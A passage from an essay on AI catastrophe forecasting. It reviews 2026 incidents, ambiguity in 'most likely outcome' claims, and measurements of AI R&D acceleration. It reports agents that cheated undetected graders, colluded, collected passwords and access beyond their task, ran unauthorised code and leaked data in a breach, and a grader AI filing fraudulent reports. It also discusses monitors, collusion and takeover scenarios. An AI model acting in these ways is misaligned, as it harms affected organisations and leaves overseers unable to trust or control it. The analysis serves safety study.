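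California requires companies to report four kinds of incident, three of them only if they cause physical harm. One of those three covers only incidents that involve 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These rules largely defeat the purpose of a warning, because a failure counts only after it has done the sort of damage the warning was meant to prevent. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses too, and to report an AI's escape from its controls whether or not it hurts anyone.

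Disclosure has to include enough detail for others to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides possible causes into those in the system, such as its training data; those in the situation, such as malicious text that the agent reads; and errors of understanding, such as mistaking what the user wanted. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used, which few outsiders get. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that draws on publications by OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that public accounts often contain very little information.

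The Hugging Face case is the main exception. OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research investigated separately and published their own. Other developers could learn much more from these reports than from the statement that an incident resembled earlier ones.

### Acting on what people learned

People did act on the failures of 2026, sometimes at considerable cost.

| Case | How outsiders learned of it | What changed |
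|---|---|---|
| Long-running research model | OpenAI described it on 20 July | OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures, then restored limited access |
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July | OpenAI paused some training and widened its monitoring; California's governor ordered proposals for a broader reporting law |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | The agency began repairs; the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review |
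| German wiki | Outside researchers published it | OpenAI accepted that it needed standards for disclosure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Through news reports | OpenAI shelved the release |

After Hugging Face, OpenAI paused a form of training on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitors on all training and testing in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also set clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Forlini reports that OpenAI's models can also no longer reach the live internet during training or testing.

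The Australian government was already planning AI legislation for 2027 before the incident. The legislation may require AI companies to report security breaches by their products, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). A breach that did little direct harm may therefore lead to a law that covers worse ones, as defenders of trial and error hope.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example for this view, because OpenAI shelved the model after alignment tests, before it reached the public. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI had begun to demand "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, and its decision on Astra fits that demand.

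Christiano feared that nothing would force companies to fix alignment while their products were selling well. OpenAI's shelved release is weak evidence against this. But no law required the delay, and a competitor could have gained from it. Nobody has yet seen what a company would do if successive models kept failing the tests for a year.

### Whether the causes are the same

The small failures of 2026 seem to share causes. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating because the automatic graders didn't catch it. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The hacking test that led to the July breach had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In the hospital case, an automatic grader also failed to flag the agent's conduct consistently.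 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist whom Forlini quotes, thinks that a system that rewards undetected cheating makes more of it likely.

This is encouraging because a single fix to the graders might prevent many kinds of misconduct. It is less clear whether that fix would also help prevent a takeover.

The July incident might teach us something, because researchers can now study a real case of how groups of AIs come to break rules and what makes some members hold out. Some of the agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting passwords and access that could be useful to the group. This resembles a central step in the argument that an AI would seize control, which is that it would acquire power because power helps with almost any goal. One agent balked at running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent told it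 to. A few others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

But these agents were mostly trying to get a good score. Their behavior is a fairly clear example of Barak's bounded misalignment, since even their bizarre crimes were related to the test. An AI that took over to pursue a hidden long-term aim would have a different motive. Training it to stop cheating on tests might leave that aim unchanged and better hidden.

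The evidence for Barak's hope that AIs can monitor each other is mixed. Agents meant to work separately did combine, and that sort of cooperation would defeat a team of monitors. But the monitors that OpenAI later ran over the July records showed no sign of joining in, and they caught a great deal. On 6 October, an AI that OpenAI was using as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. This one case shows that a monitor can itself fail, but not that monitors will conspire with the models they watch.

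A modest version of the fourth requirement can be tested now. If people learn from small failures, the repairs they make after one should prevent the next. The clean-up of 5 July failed this test within three days, because staff had repaired the damage without understanding why the agents were communicating. The August changes were far more thorough and drew on a proper investigation, but the 19 published cases can't show whether they worked. Most of those cases happened before the changes, and the few later ones may be incomplete, since OpenAI took months to find many of the earlier cases and there may be autumn incidents that nobody has found.

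The 2026 record meets the third requirement best, since people acted and OpenAI gave up training time and a product release. It meets the first two late and unevenly, and it meets them at all mostly because one company looked for problems and chose to disclose them. The fourth is untested in the most important case. None of these agents had a realistic chance of taking control of more than some companies' computers, so nobody has seen whether the lessons would hold on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

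## What "the most likely outcome" means

Barak's hot mess, Barnett's slow drift in AI values and the extinction that Bensinger and colleagues expect rest on different assumptions, so they don't necessarily conflict. For example, someone could agree with Bensinger and colleagues to expect extinction if anybody builds superintelligence with methods like today's, doubt that anybody will, and still share Barak's guess.

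These writers disagree about AI, but it's hard to tell how much without knowing what each means by "most likely". The mode, or most probable outcome, depends on how the forecaster divides up the possible futures (the partition), which futures they set aside beforehand (the condition), and how much detail each outcome includes. A forecaster who changes any of these can get a different answer without learning anything new about AI.

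### The year in the title

The title of *AI 2027* shows how a mode can mislead. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explained the date in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published at the launch in April 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

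Even the most likely year for an event can have an 80% chance of being too early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because a breakthrough can bring the date forward only as far as today, while a war or a ban could push it back by decades. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found the same shape on two public forecasting sites in 2025. He writes in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that both sites' forecasts for human-level AI peaked around the end of 2027 but had a median of 2031.

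The forecasters behind the scenario's timeline were in a similar position. Schwarz wrote in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that every forecast based on a model had 2027 among the most likely years for AI to outdo the best human programmers. The forecasters' medians, however, were 2028, 2030 and 2033. In *Comments on "AI 2027"*, Randaly (2025) found it "very odd" to put 2027 in the title when the medians were all later, and worried that events would seem to disprove the warning just before people needed it. Lifland replied that each forecaster's mode was roughly 2027 and that the people with the 2033 median had not written the scenario. Both were right about the numbers, but most people who hear of a forecast see only its title, and few would guess that the year in it was a mode.

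The confusion appeared in newspapers in the winter of 2025–26, when the team published a new model with later dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror that compared the old mode with medians or with the output of the new model. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from the 2027 in the title added a year to that delay, because 2027 was the mode.

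Some articles also mistook Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's, because the model's website showed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Comparing that with Kokotajlo's old mode would suggest an eight-year delay, although neither man had moved his median by more than four years. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its forecast dates have since moved earlier.

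### Likely steps that make an unlikely story

Dates are the easy case because years have a natural order and agreed boundaries. A scenario also has to specify what governments do, which inventions appear, and what goals the AIs have. Harms describes the method of *AI 2027* as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. He says this invites the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take.

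A made-up project with ten stages shows why. Each stage independently has a 70% chance of taking one month and a 30% chance of taking four. A planner who picks the most likely length for every stage gets a total of ten months. That is the most likely single course of events, but it has only a 2.8% chance of happening. There are 120 different ways for exactly three stages to run late, each with a chance of only 0.2%. Together they have a 27% chance, and they all take 19 months, which makes 19 months the most likely total.

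The same arithmetic explains another distinction in the AI Futures Project's correction. Setting each of the model's many uncertain inputs to its median gives one date. Running the model many times with inputs drawn at random gives a range of dates, and the median of that range can be quite different. In the made-up project, the median length of every stage is one month, so median inputs give a total of ten months, but the median total is 19 months.

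Choosing the most likely next step each time may not lead to the most likely path overall. Suppose that after a serious incident an AI company has a 60% chance of pausing and a 40% chance of carrying on. If it pauses, three things are equally likely to happen next, so each of those paths has a 20% chance overall. If it carries on, there is a 90% chance that its rivals do too, so that path has a 36% chance. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will have the company pause, and will end up with a path that has a 20% chance instead of the one that has 36%.

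Language models face the same problem because they write a piece of text one fragment at a time. *Auto-regressive language models don’t necessarily sample the most probable sentences* (2022) explains that the probability of a whole text is

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of the next word given all the earlier ones. In general, nobody can maximise this product by maximising its factors one at a time, because an early choice changes which later words are likely. The same post adds that the likeliest next word is often the most boring one.

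In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said that a scenario listing the most likely thing at each point might give a "degenerate" result with too few crazy events. He imagined a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer choosing the most likely outcome each month would always leave it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%. With ten independent kinds of event like this, the chance that none happens in two years is less than one in a thousand. Lifland thought the AI 2027 team probably should have included more surprises, although critics could then have called each one far-fetched.

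Harms makes the same complaint, calling the scenario unrealistically smooth. His examples of what might interrupt it include tariffs on computer chips, a terrorist attack, a war and a criminal chief executive. Adding a couple of such events would make the story as strange as real history tends to be, but also less probable, since those particular events probably won't happen. He predicts that people will look back on the scenario and think it was too fast, because it left out something unlikely that happened anyway.

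### The black image

Lifland had discussed this problem online about six months after the scenario came out. A commenter, Cole Wyeth, had written that the story was faster than its authors' mode. Lifland replied that it was faster than their median but close to most of their modes, though he meant only the mode for the date. He thought the mode was not well defined for most of the story's other choices, because it depends on how you define the categories and which past events you take as given.

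Another participant answered that combining the most likely steps does not give the most likely overall outcome, and that with delays, the resulting date will usually be too early. An example from the discussion shows how far the most likely outcome, or mode, can be from anything people should expect. A computer colours each pixel of an image black with 51% probability and white with 49% probability, independently of the others.

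The most likely image is completely black, because changing any pixel to white replaces a factor of 0.51 in the image's probability with 0.49. But only one image is completely black, while an enormous number have a fairly even mixture of black and white. If the image has 10,000 pixels, about 95% of the results will have between 4,800 and 5,000 white ones. You could run the program for the rest of your life without seeing an image that was even 60% black. According to the commenter, the problem remains even if neighbouring pixels tend to match.

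The documentation for Stan, a program for statistical modelling, describes how this happens with ordinary bell curves. When many quantities each follow a bell curve, the most probable point is the one where every quantity takes its central value. As the number of quantities grows, almost all random draws land in a thin shell some distance from that point, because there is so little space close to it. With a hundred independent quantities, a typical draw is about ten standard deviations from the centre, even though most of the individual quantities are within one standard deviation of their central values.

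A detailed AI scenario is like one particular image. It might be more probable than any other equally detailed story and still be misleading about how many wars, breakthroughs or accidents to expect. The commenter borrowed a remedy from physics. Physicists study something like the pressure of a box of gas rather than the most likely position of every molecule. For the image, the equivalent could be the share of white pixels, which is most likely to be 49%. Forecasters can likewise choose the feature of the future that matters to them and find its most likely value. For learning from a catastrophe, the relevant feature is whether people could still find out what went wrong and use that knowledge.

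### Where to draw the lines

Choosing a feature removes much of the useless detail, but the forecaster still has to divide its possible values into categories. In Lifland's example, the feature is an AI's goals. If you divide the possible goals very finely, the most likely category may be that the AI is very well aligned, since any particular wrong goal is improbable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of good alignment and a 10% chance of each of seven kinds of misalignment. Good alignment is the most likely of the eight categories, but there is a 70% chance that the AI is misaligned.

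The *AI 2027* team therefore chose between alignment and misalignment first, and then picked one of the more likely wrong goals. Lifland told AXRP that the goal in the story had a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing in that order seems sensible, because people care much more about whether an AI is aligned than about which wrong goal it has. But it means that the team's answer depends partly on the order of the questions.

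He gave a similar example about inventions. A writer who asks month by month which breakthrough will happen may never include any, because no particular one is likely in any given month. A writer who first assumes there will be a few breakthroughs before AI overtakes human programmers, and then asks which ones, will include some. The team took the second approach and included two improvements to AI memory and reasoning, though each might have had less than a 50% chance of arriving that soon.

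Even quantities with real units, such as the length of a takeoff, don't entirely avoid the problem, because the mode of a continuous quantity depends on the scale. A participant in *Why doesn't sampling fail when optimizing does?*, a discussion among Stan's users, calls the mode "a consequence of an arbitrary parameterization", meaning that it can change when someone describes the same quantity in a different but equally valid way.

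Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that takeoff will last more than a year, and that it is as likely to last three times that long as a third that long. One common curve that fits this view is a lognormal distribution with a spread of 1. If we sort its possibilities by month, takeoff is most likely to end in the fifth month, at just over 5%. If we sort them into periods that double in length (one to two months, two to four, four to eight, eight to sixteen, and so on), the most likely period is eight to sixteen months, at 27%. The same forecast gives both answers. Its median is twelve months either way, which is a good reason to prefer medians for dates and durations.

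Outcomes such as extinction and disempowerment have no median, and expert knowledge doesn't supply one correct list of them. A sensible list groups futures that people would prepare for in the same way, or futures that would leave people equally able to recover. These two rules can produce different categories, so the most likely outcome can depend on the rule.

### One forecast with several answers

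The table gives a made-up forecast for the outcomes this disagreement is about. Its numbers illustrate how the mode behaves and are not estimates of the real risk. Each future appears once, under its final outcome, so a future with a serious but survivable accident in 2028 and extinction in 2035 counts as extinction.

| Outcome | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow | Overall, with a 40% chance of fast takeoff | Overall, with a 60% chance of fast takeoff |
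|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 40% | 50% | 46% | 44% |
| Extinction | 30% | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Takeover with survivors | 20% | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| Recoverable failure | 10% | 25% | 19% | 16% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0% | 15% | 9% | 6% |

Each overall figure is an average of the figures for fast and slow takeoff, weighted by the chance of each. With a 40% chance of fast takeoff, the probability of extinction is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%, or 15%.

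If *p* is the chance of a fast takeoff, extinction has a probability of 0.05 + 0.25*p* and recoverable failure has a probability of 0.25 − 0.15*p*. When *p* is 40%, recoverable failure is the most likely bad outcome, at 19% compared with 15% for extinction. The two are equally likely, at 17.5%, when *p* is 50%. When *p* rises to 60%, extinction is more likely than recoverable failure, by 20% to 16%. Two people could therefore agree completely about what each kind of takeoff would bring, differ slightly about how likely a fast one is, and name different outcomes as the most likely catastrophe.

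The condition matters as much as takeoff speed. With the chance of fast takeoff held at 40%:

- Among all futures, the most likely outcome is no catastrophe, at 46%.
- Among bad futures, it is a recoverable failure, at 35% (19 out of 54).
- Among takeovers, it is extinction, at 58% (15 out of 26), if every extinction in the table follows a takeover.

An optimist, an advocate of trial and error, and someone who expects extinction could each quote one of these lines and correctly report the same forecast.

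The most likely bad outcome also depends on how outcomes are grouped. Extinction, takeover with survivors and gradual disempowerment would be very different for the people affected, but in this forecast all three are permanent losses of control. Together they total 35%, assuming a 40% chance of fast takeoff, well ahead of recoverable failure at 19%. If the three were counted separately and recoverable failures were split into cyberattacks at 10% and everything else at 9%, extinction would be the most likely bad outcome at 15%, although the risks themselves would be the same.

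The merged category suits the question of learning better, because nobody could act on what they learned after any of the three outcomes it combines. It is also less sensitive to takeoff speed. Permanent loss of control has a probability of 0.25 + 0.25*p*, so in this forecast it is more likely than recoverable failure whenever fast takeoff has any chance, and more likely than no catastrophe once that chance passes about 71%. With the original five categories, a forecaster could truthfully say that the most likely catastrophe leaves people able to learn from it, even though nearly two-thirds of catastrophes in the same forecast would not.

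### Reading the published claims again

Greenblatt's original estimates give about a 75% chance that somebody survives if AIs take over. The reader on Redwood Research's site thought AIs much less likely to care about people, which implies an 88% chance that industrial expansion kills most people. If it kills everyone in three-fifths of those cases, as in Greenblatt's figures, and his other risks stay the same, the chance of extinction after a takeover is about 57%, making extinction more likely than survival.

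This disagreement doesn't come from the wording. Both answers are conditional on a takeover, and each has more than half the probability. An outcome with more than half remains the most likely however the others are grouped, so only splitting it up could change that. Greenblatt's 75% would have to be split into at least three parts before extinction was as likely as the largest of them. How outcomes are divided matters most when none has a majority, which is usually the case in longer lists of catastrophes.

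The ranking of Barak's hot mess depends much more on how one divides the list. Suppose, for illustration, that given a bad future, the hot mess has a 40% chance, an AI takeover 25%, a seizure of power by a few people 20%, and a victory for authoritarian countries 15%. The hot mess is then the most likely outcome by a wide margin. But if it is split according to which event completes the catastrophe, with 16% for war, 13% for an engineered disease and 11% for a slow collapse of institutions, takeover becomes the most likely catastrophe, even though its chance is still 25%.

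There is a decent case for keeping the hot mess as one category. If stronger institutions and better relations between governments would help with all the paths it includes, anyone planning a response has little reason to separate them. But by the same reasoning, someone worried about alignment could put every takeover into one category, regardless of what the AI wanted or how many people it killed. An outcome shouldn't count as the most likely just because someone defined it broadly and divided the alternatives.

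"Hot mess" also describes a cause of catastrophe rather than an outcome like extinction. A muddle of job losses, panic and secret programmes could end with everyone dead, with AI systems in charge, or with a chastened government and a long inquiry. Someone could believe both that most catastrophes would begin as a hot mess and that most would end in extinction. So knowing that a hot mess is the most likely cause doesn't help much in judging whether anyone could learn from the catastrophe.

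Adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability. Barak's illustration of a hot mess contains at least eight steps, from people losing their jobs to one side striking first. If each of eight steps had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole path would have a probability of about 17%. This doesn't make the hot mess unlikely as a category, since many other paths would fit it. Similarly, showing that the plan of Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is far-fetched doesn't settle how many other plans would end the same way.

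Lifland told AXRP that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that detail gives people something specific to disagree with. The details in *AI 2027* were useful for that reason, even though he thought many of them were unlikely. A scenario is better evidence of how an outcome could happen than of how likely it is. Lifland said that writing the scenario's good ending helped the team see what success would need, and that humanity gets luckier in it than it should. The team thought the other ending, in which nearly everyone is killed, was more likely. That judgement assumes the story's earlier events, including an intelligence explosion in 2027, so it doesn't give the chance of extinction across all futures.

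### Stating the claim properly

Someone who says that a certain AI catastrophe is the most likely should:

1. State the condition, such as all futures, those in which AI does serious harm, or those in which AI takes over.
2. Give a deadline. Gradual disempowerment might take decades, so it has little chance of being the most likely outcome by 2030 and a better one by 2100.
3. List the alternatives, and make sure that each future fits only one of them.
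4. Sort the list either by causes or by results.
5. Keep the items at a similar level of detail, or explain why one of them is much broader.
6. Give the probabilities of the leading outcome and the runner-up. A lead of 19% to 15% is smaller than anyone's uncertainty about these numbers.
7. Try at least one other reasonable grouping and say whether the answer changes.
8. Name the assumption that would most easily reverse the answer, and say how far it would have to move.

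A careful claim based on the invented forecast above, with 2100 as the deadline, would be: "I think there is a 40% chance of a fast takeoff. If AI has caused a catastrophe by 2100, I think there is a 65% chance that people will have permanently lost control and a 35% chance that they will have recovered. If I list extinction, takeover and gradual disempowerment separately, recoverable failure is the most likely single outcome, but extinction is more likely than recoverable failure if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 50%."

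## How much time a takeoff leaves for learning

The odds of a fast takeoff can change which catastrophe is most likely, and a fast takeoff also leaves less time to learn. A lesson helps only if people draw it and apply it before the point of no return. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other forbidden messages in May 2026, and the company didn't fix the problem thoroughly until August. That was soon enough because none of those agents could have taken over, but it would have been too late if AI had gone from clumsy hacking to being able to take over in those three months.

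### Counting the cycles

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first clear warning comes 24 months before people lose control, if AI keeps progressing at its historical pace. Suppose also that people need six months to disclose a failure, work out what caused it and repair it. The number of complete learning cycles is then

*N* = *G* / (*s* × *c*), rounded down

where *G* is the gap in months of historical progress, *s* is the speed of progress compared with the historical pace, and *c* is the length of a cycle in months.

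| Speed of progress | Time before loss of control | Complete cycles | Historical progress during one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pace | 24 months | 4 | 6 months |
| 1.3 times | 18.5 months | 3 | 7.8 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 2 | 12 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 1 | 18 months |
| 8 times | 3 months | 0 | 48 months |

The last column shows a less obvious problem with speed. By the time engineers finish a repair, the systems they apply it to are more advanced than the one that failed. At double speed, those systems are ahead by a full year of historical progress. So people would get half as many cycles, and they would probably learn less from each one about the system they were about to build.

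AI could speed up the learning too, by reading logs and testing repairs. But in each cycle people also have to decide whom to tell and what to do, and OpenAI's 83-day delay over the Medicare breach had little to do with slow analysis. If such decisions take three of the six months and AI does the rest eight times faster, the cycle takes about 3.4 months. At eight times the historical pace, people have only three months, so they still can't finish a cycle.

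The table also assumes a constant speed, which is doubtful if AI is helping to improve AI. Suppose progress starts at twice the historical pace and the speed doubles after six months. The first six months use up 12 months of historical progress, and the next three use up the other 12. People who measured the speed on the day of the warning would plan for two cycles and lose control halfway through the second.

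### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the current speed is an outside investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR published it on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took eleven weeks, ending on 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

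METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In the invented example, there would be time for three complete cycles at 1.3 times the earlier rate and one at 3 times.

The main public measurement is an index that summarises a model's results on many tests. Anthropic adapted it from one by the research group Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent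 gains, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation and saw no bottleneck to progress. METR also said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but that Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life".

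Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair worry if speed is the danger, but readers have to take METR's word for the central finding. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The figure also describes tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work such as running a company or an army.

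The episode also shows how slowly a warning can reach the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days later. At double speed, that delay was equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the historical rate.

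In 2022 Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it would also be greatly speeding up alignment research. METR estimates that the doubling has roughly happened. It is harder to say whether safety research has kept up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

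### How doubling could imply much more

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before for models to improve twice as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

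Finding better algorithms also takes both people's work and computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

*R* = √(*L* × *C*)

where *R* is the rate of discovery, *L* is research labour and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If *C* stays the same, tripling *R* takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra ends up with a very uncertain figure of about ten. It is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

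The result depends heavily on the starting figure. At METR's low end of 1.3, the same steps require algorithmic progress to be 1.6 times as fast, which takes only about 2.6 times as much labour before allowing for discoveries getting harder. That would greatly change how a laboratory works, but it would not be an extreme acceleration.

Even a fourfold increase would have surprised some experts earlier in the year. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, had thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. He said his timelines would be radically shorter if he believed it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was mainly surprised that people were surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at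 least 1.5 times.

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the gains could compound. Cotra says that extrapolating these gains leads to superintelligence within a year, but she calls the extrapolation naive because it assumes that the compounding continues.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had been revising its forecasts all year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

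After METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Counting 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measurement gives about the same figure. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive ones. The speedup put reality about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story.

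The group used several methods to date its superhuman AI researcher, which it now expects in 2027:

- Projecting the recent rate of improvement in research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty.
- Projecting how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Projecting how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the group's model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a match to a slower pace in May moves the date later.

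The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it appears, because much of the evidence comes from one company and two of the methods rely directly on METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates will be wrong together. The group also couldn't determine why its model had failed. Still, even the simplest projection, which assumes no further acceleration, gives a date in 2027.

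### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, once argued against Yudkowsky that people could learn a great deal from weaker systems before the critical try. Speaking as a private citizen in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that developers would have superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. Patel summarized superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed.

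His scenario begins with AI companies automating more and more of their own research, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the work that goes into the next system. At some point, they lose control of what they are building. Keeping a system inside a data centre might not help, because he thinks one trained entirely there could still be so capable that humans would have little chance of competing with it.

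The developers might see trouble coming and want to hold the system back. But Christiano thinks the companies' security is too weak, so someone could steal the system or the methods for building it. If the thief was a rival state such as China, the companies might feel unable to slow down even while they watched their own models go wrong. They might also miss the signs. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as calling it urgent to find out whether such AI is three, six or twelve months away.

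The interview's subtitle, quoted from the conversation, is "It would be hard for humanity to recover." Recovery would be hard in this scenario because people would face systems better than them at almost everything. If copies had leaked, no single company could switch them all off. With weak oversight, people might not recognise the loss of control until it was too late to reverse it.

Christiano expects some ordinary learning to work. He told Patel that better graders and fixes for cheating should help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to judge that solution in the months when they had the least time to do so.

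He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. In the calculation above, a real six-month pause adds one learning cycle without using any of the gap, but it adds nothing if someone has stolen the methods and continues the work.

### The case against a runaway loop

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that using AI to build better AI will set off an intelligence explosion at all. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as it appears from current data just to sustain itself.

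A simplified loop shows what that would mean. Suppose researchers make an improvement of one unit, and the better AI then produces a further improvement of *r* units, which leads to another *r*², and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback would add 11–25% to the original improvement before dying out. If *r* reached 1, each round would produce as much improvement as the last, and the process would continue without outside help.

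Naam thinks the loop is weak mainly because progress keeps getting harder. Companies have been spending exponentially more to keep up the pace, and they may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration when he wrote in September, before METR's report. That report makes it harder to say that nothing has sped up, but a single doubling isn't a runaway, since a loop with *r* below 1 can make research faster and then level off. Naam himself expects extremely rapid progress and says he could be wrong.

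Other critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt METR's explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on the long-running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic showed no such jump until late 2025, so it may have got the same one-off boost later. If so, its scores should now rise along a steeper but straight line.

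This explanation would also fit METR's lower figure for all developers, since OpenAI's earlier jump would already be part of the historical trend. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the acceleration counts against it. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess, and readers would need them to choose between the two explanations.

Computing power may also explain the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use chips to run experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver. In that case, the pace would depend more on how many chips Anthropic could buy and less on how capable Claude had become. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but grew less comfortable with them on reflection.

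### Where the loop could break

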